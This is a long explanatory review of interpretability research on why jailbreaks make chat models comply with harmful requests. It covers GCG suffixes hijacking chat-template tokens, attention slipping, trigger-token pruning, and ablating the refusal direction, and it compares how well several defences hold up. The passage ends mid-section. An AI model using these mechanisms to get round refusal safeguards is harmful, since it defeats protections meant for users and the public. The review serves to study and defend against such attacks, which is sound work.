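# Do Tokens or Internal Features Explain Why Jailbreaks Succeed?

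## What a jailbreak is and what would explain one

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. The resulting chat model will answer a question about yoga, but it will apologize and refuse when a user asks for help with a phishing campaign. A jailbreak changes the wording of such a request but keeps its aim, and the model complies. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) defines a jailbreak as requiring that the objective stay the same while refusal turns into compliance. Without the requirement of a constant objective, a user who got an answer by asking for something milder would count as an attacker.

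Refusal is harder to measure than it sounds. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched each reply for stock refusal phrases. They also had a classifier judge whether the reply contained harmful content, since a reply without those phrases can still be incoherent or useless. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, graded replies from 0 to 1 and counted a jailbreak as successful at 0.65 or above. Work on model internals often uses a measure that takes less computation. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, identify the important internal changes by their effect on the first token of the reply, because generating a whole answer after every small change would take too much computation. They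 report that this proxy works well in practice, but explaining why a reply doesn't open with a refusal does not fully explain why the model wrote the harmful answer.

People write some jailbreaks by hand. The classic kind presents the request as role-play, asking the model to voice a character or help with a story. Other attackers translate or encode the request, spread it over several turns, or have a second language model reword it until the target model complies. Adversarial suffixes are short strings, usually gibberish to a reader, that an automated search finds and the attacker places after the request.

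*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into wrappers, which embed the original request in a template, and re-writers, which paraphrase it. The distinction matters for explaining jailbreaks because a wrapper keeps the request's wording, so a researcher can compare the model's internal state at the same tokens with and without the attack. This comparison isn't possible for re-writers because paraphrasing doesn't preserve matching tokens.

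### From the prompt to the first word of the reply

A model reads text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Almost every current chat model is a transformer, a network that turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position and takes nothing away by overwriting. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

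$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. (They leave out a rescaling step, which for a fixed input changes little in the picture.) Because everything is a sum, the vector at the top of the stack equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component below it. A researcher can therefore take the sum apart and see how much each component put in. Most explanations of jailbreaks rest on this property.

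The two kinds of component do different work. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position the head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position and at its own, and the matches become weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It then adds up what it reads from those positions in proportion to the weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues write the contribution of token $i$ to token $j$ as

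$$A_{j,i}\, W x_i,$$

with $A_{j,i}$ the attention weight, $x_i$ the vector at token $i$, and $W$ a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. So a token's influence through a head is a weight times a content. A token with a large weight and an empty content does nothing, and since the weights in a head sum to 1, whatever weight the attack tokens gain, other tokens lose.

Attention is also the only way information moves from one position to another, and in chat models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A suffix placed after the request therefore cannot change the vectors at the request's own tokens, only those at later positions. A role-play frame placed before the request can change how the model represents the request itself.

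The chat template then adds fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last of these. The fixed tokens are the same for every prompt, so if their vectors differ between a refused request and a successful jailbreak, attention must have carried the difference there. Much of the research therefore looks at these chat-template tokens, also called post-instruction tokens.

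### Features, and the tools for finding them

An activation vector of several thousand numbers doesn't explain anything until someone can interpret it. Individual neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature usually means a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. The projection $\phi^\top h$ of the current vector $h$ onto the direction $\phi$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should strengthen the concept's effect on behaviour. The best-known example in jailbreak research is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's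 mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. They add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that other structures that affect whether it refuses may go unnoticed.

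Taking the difference of two means requires the researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

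The encoder, on the left, takes the activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary; the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's own vector by its strength and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises a sum of two terms, which *Latent Terms* (2026) states in their common form:

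$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises total feature strength, so the network learns to use few active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The dictionaries are large, and even the smallest one that Assogba and colleagues used has about 65,000 features. Roughly 99% of features are inactive on a given prompt, according to Swain and Dutta.

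A person or another model then reads the passages of text on which a feature is most active and names the feature. This method has two weaknesses. First, the SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and its features cannot explain what it leaves out. When Assogba and colleagues edit features inside a running model, they add the leftover error back in to avoid damaging the computation. Second, the names are guesses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that training yields one sparse description that reconstructs the data well, with no guarantee that it is the only one. They also point out that automated scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even on random structure.

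A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the idea in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace links between features. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link between an early feature and a later one runs through many neurons and changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct influence of an early feature on a later one at the same position is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the dot product describes the model in general. The dot product can also be negative, which means that activity in the early feature lowers the later one. This matters for jailbreaks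 because a feature that would have supported refusal may be inactive only because other features suppress it.

In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that close to half of the active features in late layers are near copies of single neurons. The remaining features vary more between training runs and track the MLP's computation less well, although transcoders do pick up some fine-grained concepts that neurons miss, such as particular two-word phrases. A transcoder feature used to explain a jailbreak may therefore reflect how the model works, or it may partly be an artifact of the transcoder's training.

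### Three positions and a toy model

Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who study suffixes, attribute an attack's success to what its tokens send, through attention, to the chat-template tokens just before the reply. Arditi and colleagues are the main source for the view that a single internal direction carries refusal and that attacks succeed by suppressing it. Kumar and Ahuja think that different attacks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, so each success must be explained by its own set of features.

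These views may not conflict, as an invented example helps show. Suppose the last token position before the reply computes a single refusal score. The score is the attention weight on the request times the request's content, plus the same product for the other tokens, and the model refuses if the total is above 2. The request's content is always 5, which pushes towards refusal.

| Prompt | Request | Other tokens | Score | Outcome |
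|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8 × 5 | 0.2 × 0 | 4.0 | refusal |
| Attack A | 0.2 × 5 | 0.8 × (−1) | 0.2 | compliance |
| Attack B | 0.6 × 5 | 0.4 × (−6) | 0.6 | compliance |

Attack A draws attention away from the request, and its own content hardly matters. Attack B leaves most of the attention where it was, but its content pushes strongly against refusal. Both attacks suppress the same internal quantity, as measuring the score would show, but tracing the tokens would show that they do so by different routes. Real models have many heads and layers, and the request's own content may change too, so many more routes are possible.

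### What would count as evidence

The weakest evidence is correlation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe succeeds, the activations at that layer contain the information, but the layer may not compute refusal and later layers may not use the information. Joshi and colleagues give the standard alternative explanation, that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. A probe on feature activations can also miss that an attack has turned off a safety feature, because the feature would look the same if it were irrelevant to the prompt.

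Attention weights are also correlational evidence, and they are only one of the two factors in the product. In the toy model, the attack tokens have a weight of 0.8 under attack A and 0.4 under attack B. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that B is much milder, although both attacks get a harmful answer. Barez and colleagues note that more elaborate methods for scoring each input token's influence can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

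To show that a behaviour depends on something, researchers remove it and run the model again. This is ablation. They can block attention from one group of tokens to another, clamp an SAE or transcoder feature to zero, or delete a direction from the residual stream. For a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, the last of these replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x,$$

which leaves everything in $x$ except its component along $\hat{r}$. If a model stops refusing after the deletion, its refusals needed that direction, at least on the prompts in the test. Swain and Dutta turn the same logic into a score for single features: the share of refused prompts that flip to compliance when they clamp the feature to zero.

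In the toy model, setting the attack tokens' content to zero under attack B raises the score to 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, and the model refuses again. Under attack A, the same ablation raises the score to only 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the model still complies. So success depends on the attack's content in B but not in A, a difference that can't be seen in the weights or the final scores.

Ablation can mislead in two ways. It can miss a component that matters, because other components may do the same job once the first is gone. It can also be mistaken for evidence about how a jailbreak works. If deleting a component stops the model from refusing plain harmful requests, then refusal depends on that component, but a given jailbreak may work by interfering with something else.

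In the converse test, steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, often at every token position, and see whether the behaviour appears. Arditi and colleagues got refusals of harmless requests this way, so the added vector was sufficient to cause refusal under those conditions. Kumar and Ahuja warn that adding too little may do nothing, while adding too much may push the model into states it never normally enters and produce nonsense. Steering also reveals little about how an attack worked, since adding 2 to the score restores refusal against both toy attacks (2.2 for A, 2.6 for B) even though they work differently.

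Activation patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. The result depends on the direction of the copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace". Copying activations from the broken run into the working one shows that one attention head, one neuron and the embeddings of the two words are each necessary. Copying from the working run into the broken one identifies only the neuron, because restoring it restores everything downstream.

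With jailbreaks, patching from the refused request into the successful attack tests whether undoing one of the attack's changes restores refusal. Patching the other way tests whether that change is enough by itself to cause compliance. When a researcher patches the attention weights, only the second test distinguishes the two toy attacks. In the first test, restoring the normal weights, 0.8 and 0.2, makes the model refuse under either attack (3.8 for A, 2.8 for B). This could be misread as showing that both attacks succeed by drawing attention away alone. The second test puts each attack's weights into the run with no attack. A's weights alone lower the score to 1.0, and the model complies. B's weights alone give 3.0, and B's content alone, at the normal weights, gives 2.8. The model refuses both times, so attack B needs both of its changes.

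Patching is harder in a real model. The two prompts usually differ in length, so it is unclear which token corresponds to which. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip the request's token vectors until the lengths match, a scheme they call arbitrary, though alternatives gave similar results. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the copied value may also not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same work in parallel, or the behaviour may depend on a spread-out subspace that no single patch captures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along one direction can mislead. That direction may combine two unrelated ones, one that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, and another that can affect the output but plays no part in the normal computation. Patching along the combined direction then changes the model's behaviour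 even though the model does not normally use that direction.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that papers often leave the assumptions behind their causal claims unstated. Two such assumptions are that the components under test account for every causal pathway and that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. For a proposed mechanism to be convincing, therefore, patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and both effects should hold on prompts that the researcher did not use to find the mechanism.

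### Explaining one jailbreak or all of them

Most of these tests report averages over a set of prompts, which may not be the right goal. A global explanation accounts for all jailbreaks or a whole class of them, while a local explanation accounts for the success of one particular jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja define a local explanation as a minimal set of changes to readable features that would have made the model refuse that prompt. "The refusal score fell below 2" is a correct global explanation of both toy attacks, and it may be all that anyone needs for monitoring a model. But it would not help an engineer who tried to undo attack A by deleting the attack's content.

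Local explanations are detailed, but each applies to a single input. Joshi and colleagues class them as counterfactual claims about what would have happened on that input if one thing had been different. Extending such a claim to other inputs requires a further model of how the parts interact. There may also be more than one local explanation for the same input. Either restoring the normal attention weights or deleting the attack's content is enough to make the model refuse attack B. Both are minimal single changes, so a method that stops at the first one it finds will identify only half of what made the attack work.

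## The case that the attack's tokens explain its success

Adding a suffix to a harmful request changes neither the model nor the request, so if the model then complies instead of refusing, the change must result from the added tokens. This is true of any attack that wraps a request in extra text, so it explains almost nothing about a particular attack. A claim worth testing specifies which added tokens matter, where in the model they act and how strongly, and it should help predict which attacks succeed.

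Most of the evidence comes from a single 2023 attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG is an automated search that swaps tokens in a suffix and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. GCG suffixes suit this kind of study because they have no evident meaning, so they are unlikely to work by telling the model a story or giving it an excuse. Each suffix also sits in one block after the request, so a researcher can separate it cleanly from other parts of the prompt.

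Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with 741 harmful instructions, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. They checked their findings on two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some suffixes worked on only a few instructions, while others, which they call more universal, worked on many that the GCG search had never used. A token-level explanation therefore has to account for both why suffixes work at all and why some work on so many more instructions than others.

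### Cutting the path from the suffix to the reply

A suffix cannot change the request's own vectors, so it can influence the reply in only two ways. The chat-template tokens can attend to the suffix and pass information from it to the reply, or, once generation begins, the reply's tokens can attend to it directly.

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the first route, attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, and nearly all the attacks failed. The template tokens could still attend to the harmful request, and the suffix was still in the prompt.

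The architecture guarantees part of this result. If no template position can attend to the suffix in any layer, the suffix cannot affect the first token of the reply, so the model should begin much as it would for the bare request, which it refuses. Once a model starts refusing, it usually continues. Blocking this attention therefore does not by itself show whether the suffix's influence through the template tokens goes beyond making an agreeable first word more likely.

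Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by keeping the block and making the reply begin affirmatively, so that the model no longer had to choose its opening. The later tokens of the reply could also read the suffix directly, but the block still stopped most of the attacks. For those attacks, an affirmative opening plus direct access to the suffix was not enough, and the model also needed whatever the suffix had added at the template positions. Some of the attacks that succeeded despite the block may have owed little to the suffix, because forcing an affirmative opening is itself a jailbreak technique.

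Blocking shows that a route is necessary. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether it is also sufficient, using 300 pairs of runs, each with one successful and one failed attack. They copied the attention outputs at the template positions from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. An attention output is the whole vector that an attention layer adds at a position, so it reflects both how much the position attended to each token and the information it took from each.

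Together the tests locate the mechanism quite precisely. Ben-Tov and colleagues call it shallow because it runs through the few template tokens just before the reply. However, the patching test can't distinguish between two ways a suffix might succeed. The suffix might counteract refusal, or it might displace information from the request. The copied vectors combine information from the suffix and the request, so copying them would transfer the effect in either case. Telling the two apart requires a measure that separates the suffix's contribution from the request's.

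### Measuring how far the suffix takes over

The dominance score provides such a split. It starts from what each token contributes through attention, its weight times its content. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, the contributions to position $j$ add up to

$$Y_{T \to j} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i \in T} A^{h}_{j,i}\, W^{h} x_i .$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads of one layer, and $A$, $W$ and $x$ are the attention weight, the head's matrix and the token's vector, as before. Summing over every token that $j$ can read gives the full attention output, $Y_j$. Written as a share of that total, the dominance of the group is

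$$D_{T \to j} = \frac{\langle Y_{T \to j},\, Y_j \rangle}{\lVert Y_j \rVert^2}.$$

The dot product in the numerator measures how much the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total. Dividing by the total's squared length makes all the groups' shares add up to 1.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, a template position receives (4, 1) from the suffix and (0, 2) from the request. The total is (4, 3), and its squared length is 25. The suffix's share is (4 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 25 = 0.76 and the request's is (0 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 25 = 0.24. The score thus depends on what the tokens send as well as on their attention weights. A group's share is negative if its contribution points against the total.

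By this measure, GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant at the template positions as the other types of suffix in the comparison. The comparison is needed because any text placed just before the template will probably have some influence there, so a high score alone could reflect only the suffix's position. Ben-Tov and colleagues call what GCG suffixes do "hijacking", meaning that the suffix takes over how the template tokens absorb the context before them.

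They also found that the more universal suffixes were the stronger hijackers, which is probably the best argument for the token-level view. The larger a suffix's share of what reaches the template positions, the less effect the wording of the request has there, so the same suffix should work with more requests. The explanation therefore covers why some suffixes are more universal than others, as well as why suffixes work at all. However, the finding is a correlation, and a search that produces a highly universal suffix might produce strong hijacking as a by-product.

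When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened hijacking in the running model, attack success fell by at least half, and the model lost little of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. This suggests that hijacking is more than a by-product, since weakening a by-product would not be expected to reduce attack success. But the drop was much smaller than the near-total failure that followed the full block. A defender has a harder task than an experimenter, who knows exactly which tokens are the suffix and can block all of them.

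The score measures the suffix's share of everything that attention writes at a position, whether or not it relates to refusal, and the interventions only partly make up for this limitation. In the invented case, if only the second number affected refusal, the request would supply two-thirds of the relevant signal, even though the suffix dominates the vector as a whole. The score also leaves out what the MLP layers then do with the attention output.

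### Attention slipping away from the request

If the suffix gains influence at the template positions, the request may lose some. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss. They looked at how the last token of the prompt divides its attention. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$ they added up the attention weights on the tokens of the harmful request, and then compared the sum with and without the attack:

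$$\mathrm{ar}^{h,l} = \frac{p_a^{h,l}}{p_b^{h,l}}.$$

The rate is a head's attention on the request when the attack's text surrounds or follows it, divided by the head's attention on the same request alone. A rate of 1 means the attack did not reduce that attention, and a rate of 0.3 means the request kept 30% of it.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG with 60-token suffixes on 100 harmful requests and four models: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The attention rate fell in all four between the start and the end of the search. In Gemma2-9B, the median over all heads and layers went from about 0.8 to about 0.3. It started at 0.8 rather than 1 because any 60 extra tokens will draw some attention from the request. The suffix's length stayed the same during the search, so the further fall to 0.3 must come from the tokens the search chose.

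Hu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two other kinds of attack. AutoDAN searches for fluent text that frames the request, and many-shot jailbreaking places the request after made-up conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. They used only eight of these conversations per prompt because longer prompts exceeded the available memory. Neither attack offers a natural series of steps from failure to success, so they built one by taking finished attacks and replacing a random share of the added tokens with the letter "x", from all of them down to none. As more of the real text remained, attack success went up and the attention rate went down.

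This is weaker evidence than the GCG result. Real sentences probably draw more attention than a row of x's whether or not they belong to an attack, so the rate might have fallen just as much with a harmless story of the same length. Testing such a story would settle this. The fact that attention and success move together during an attack also does not show that one causes the other, and later evidence suggests that attention shifts do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

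Hu and colleagues tested an intervention called Attention Sharpening. Before the model turns its raw attention scores into weights, the method divides the scores for the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1. This exaggerates the differences between those scores but leaves the prompt's total attention unchanged. The test set contained only attacks that had already succeeded, so the success rate without sharpening was 100%. With sharpening, it averaged 51% across the four models. The models' answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse, beating those of an older reference model 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%.

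Sharpening can either increase or reduce attention to the request, so the drop in attack success does not confirm that restoring this attention restores refusal. Suppose a head attends to one attack token and one request token, and the attack token's raw score is higher by 1. At the normal temperature of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.4, the difference in scores grows to 2.5 and the weights become 0.92 and 0.08, so the request gets even less attention. Hu and colleagues suggest that where attention concentrates on the attack's text, the harmful request may be lost altogether, so that the attack fails for a different reason. A test of the slipping hypothesis would therefore need to count how many of the blocked attacks ended in refusals.

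The defence also partly held up when the attacker could search against it. GCG succeeded 42% of the time on average against the undefended models, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement was in the models that had been easiest to attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 63% to 11%, while on Llama3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. These results are useful for judging the defence but are weak evidence about the mechanism, since a sharpened model may simply be harder to search against.

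Slipping and hijacking are related but separate claims about the same place in the prompt. Attention that leaves the request could go to the marker at the start of the prompt or to the template itself instead of the attack's tokens. An attack could also dominate a position with a modest attention weight if the vectors it sends are large. The attention rate cannot detect this, because it measures only weights.

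### Do a few trigger tokens do the work?

The discussion so far has considered the attack's text as a whole. A user who wants to know why a particular prompt worked would ideally have a short list of the words responsible. One way to get this list is to score each token by how much the model's likelihood of complying depends on it.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, do this with gradients. They take a fixed affirmative sentence $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this," and compute the probability that the model would give it as a reply to the prompt. For each token's starting vector (its embedding) $x_i$, the score is

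$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2 .$$

The gradient describes how the log-probability of the affirmative sentence would change if the token's embedding changed slightly, and its length measures how large that change could be. The method marks the highest-scoring quarter of the prompt's tokens and multiplies their embeddings by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks the embeddings without deleting the tokens. It needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model, and it can show the user which tokens it marked.

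The score has some problems as an explanation. It is a length, so it has no sign, and a token that strongly discourages the affirmative sentence can score as high as one that encourages it. The method also scores the whole prompt, so some of the tokens it marks may belong to the harmful request rather than the attack. Finally, a gradient describes the effect of small changes. If two tokens can substitute for each other, a small change to either may have little effect, even though removing both would break the attack.

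*Token Highlighter* first tested the defence on two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The later paper on attention slipping tested it on four newer models, alongside Attention Sharpening and SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM, an older defence, randomly changes characters in 20 copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. The attacks were successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the share of these prompts that still worked.

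| Model | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 64% | 26% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47% | 28% | 9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Average | 51% | 48% | 29% |

Halving the embeddings of the top-scoring quarter of tokens stopped about half of the attacks on average, but only a quarter of them on Mistral-7B. If each attack depended on a few trigger tokens and the gradient score reliably found them, one would expect this to stop more attacks, though a trigger may still work with its embedding halved. SmoothLLM stopped more attacks by changing the prompt at random, which would make sense if success depended on many tokens. But it also made the model's ordinary answers much worse (they beat the reference model's only 66% of the time), so the strengths of the two interventions are hard to compare.

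In tests with GCG prompts, strengthening either Token Highlighter or SmoothLLM reduced attack success and raised the attention rate on the request. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the defences work by counteracting attention slipping. But both defences could equally be damaging the attack's tokens, which would then attract less attention and also pass on less of whatever information they carried.

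### What pruning finds

A more direct approach is to remove tokens from the suffix and see how many the attack can do without. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, built this into the search itself. Each suffix position gets an adjustable mask between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the token's embedding by it. The search then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i ,$$

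in which $p_i$ is the mask at position $i$ and $L$ is the number of tokens in the suffix. The first term is the usual GCG loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to a chosen affirmative reply. The second charges a small price for every token that stays switched on, with $\lambda$ setting the price, so a token that contributes nothing should drift towards zero. The method deletes tokens whose masks fall below a threshold, but if a deletion makes the loss worse, it puts them back.

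Mu and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful instructions and three models from 2023. The table shows the average share of a GCG suffix that the method could remove.

| Model | 20-token suffixes | 30-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Average | 4.1% | 7.5% |

This comes to less than one token out of 20, and a little over two out of 30. Two later variants of the attack gave averages between 1.5% and 4.5%. There were exceptions, including one suffix that shrank by 40%, from 30 tokens to 18. Mu and colleagues padded the 30-token suffixes with exclamation marks, so some of the extra tokens the method removed from them may have been padding that the search never used.

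Mu and colleagues present the result as evidence of redundancy, and it does show some. For the question of trigger tokens, it matters more that the method kept over 90% of the tokens on average. If three or four tokens were responsible for a suffix's success, the method should have been able to remove most of the others. Mu and colleagues also report that most tokens ended up with high mask values, while punctuation and function words tended to get lower ones. This suggests that a GCG suffix, at least, works as a whole, and that a list of two or three suspicious tokens would misdescribe it.

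That reading needs some care, because the method removes or keeps each token based on the loss. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the loss is below 2, and a finished suffix has a loss of 0.5. If deleting one token raises the loss to 0.7, the method restores it, even though the attack would still work without it. Pruning removes only the tokens that can be deleted without raising the loss, and the attack might still succeed without many others. The small percentages are therefore a conservative estimate of how much of the suffix is unnecessary.

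The loss also measures how probable a particular affirmative reply is. A token might raise that probability without affecting whether the model goes on to give harmful content, or affect the content without raising the probability. Mu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which doesn't show whether the reply was harmful either. On Llama-2-13B with 20-token suffixes, success fell from 74% without pruning to 66% with it, but they tested only 50 instructions, so the drop could be chance or a real effect of pruning.

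Pruning also happens while the search is still replacing tokens, so the search can fit the remaining tokens to one another. A token may then be necessary in that particular combination even though another token could have filled the same role. A better test of the trigger hypothesis would start from a finished suffix, delete tokens in various combinations with no further search, and grade the complete replies.

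A token that proves necessary may still act indirectly, through its effect on other tokens. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to become attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate amount of attention from those after them. Punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a prompt often act this way in ordinary text. Weakening the influence of the suffix's sinks cut attack success by up to 84%. This suggests that some tokens matter far more than others, which may still be compatible with the pruning result because the vector at any token depends on the tokens before it. The other tokens in the suffix may be needed to turn a neighbour into a sink or to shape what that sink passes on. No experiment described here has tested this, though it would explain why an effect that passes through a few positions still fails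 when the search drops tokens elsewhere.

The same paper also finds that the sinks produce small changes along the refusal direction, which add up over the layers and suppress the model's internal signal to refuse. Its explanation therefore involves both the tokens that cause these changes and the internal direction they affect.

### Suffixes are one kind of attack

The best of this evidence concerns GCG and close relatives on small open-weight models. Ben-Tov and colleagues found much lower dominance scores for handcrafted jailbreaks. This is unsurprising, because GCG optimises a meaningless string against the model's own probabilities, and dominating the last positions before the reply is one effective way for such a string to work. A role-play scenario placed before the request can instead change the request's own vectors.

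Attention Slipping also covers AutoDAN and many-shot prompts, but only with the weaker measure and the x-replacement test. It requires the harmful request to appear as an identifiable stretch of the prompt. When an attacker paraphrases the request or spreads it through a story, there may be no such stretch and no separate attack tokens to block, score or prune. Handcrafted attacks often succeed despite their low dominance, so jailbreaks do not always require strong hijacking.

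## The case that one internal direction explains most jailbreaks

A role-play frame, a reworded request and a string of gibberish share few words. If such different prompts get the same result, they may all change the same thing inside the model. The main candidate is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Much of the later work on jailbreaks builds on their paper.

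### From two averages to a direction

They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, then averaged the residual stream over each set. For layer $\ell$ and chat-template position $i$, the candidate direction is

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x).$$

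Subtracting one average from the other mostly cancels out what the two sets share, such as the template and the short instruction format. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, and the harmful instructions averaged (6, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 3), the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two sets.

The method produces a candidate direction for every layer and template position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that worked best at both removing refusal when ablated and causing refusal when added. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same basic method to two newer models, comparing activations with the direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B.

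The original experiments covered 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, deleting one direction from the residual stream made the model answer harmful requests that it had refused, with little damage to its general abilities. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless requests. Refusal therefore depended on a surprisingly small part of the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions.

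The name "refusal direction" describes only these effects. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger, or something without a simple name. The ablation result also concerns plain requests, so further evidence is needed to show that jailbreak prompts cause a similar change.

Arditi and colleagues provided limited evidence for this by studying one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests normally align strongly with the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that usually contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A suffix can't change the vectors at the request's own tokens,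 so any sign of harm there was still present, but the suffix kept it from reaching the last token, where the model prepares its reply.

### Taking a vector from one attack and testing it on others

Testing one suffix can't show that different kinds of attack have anything in common. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak using 352 harmful prompts. The types included role-play personas, instructions that rule out the usual refusal phrases, requests for the answer as a poem, requests split into pieces, and GCG suffixes. Most of the experiments used four models that are easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The paper used a smaller set of attacks on three Llama models that resist most of the other attacks.

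For each effective type of jailbreak $j$, they computed a jailbreak vector from pairs of prompts, one with the jailbreak and one with the same request alone:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(x \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(x)\big].$$

The activations $h$ come from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and $D$ contains 282 requests. The vector measures how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state on average.

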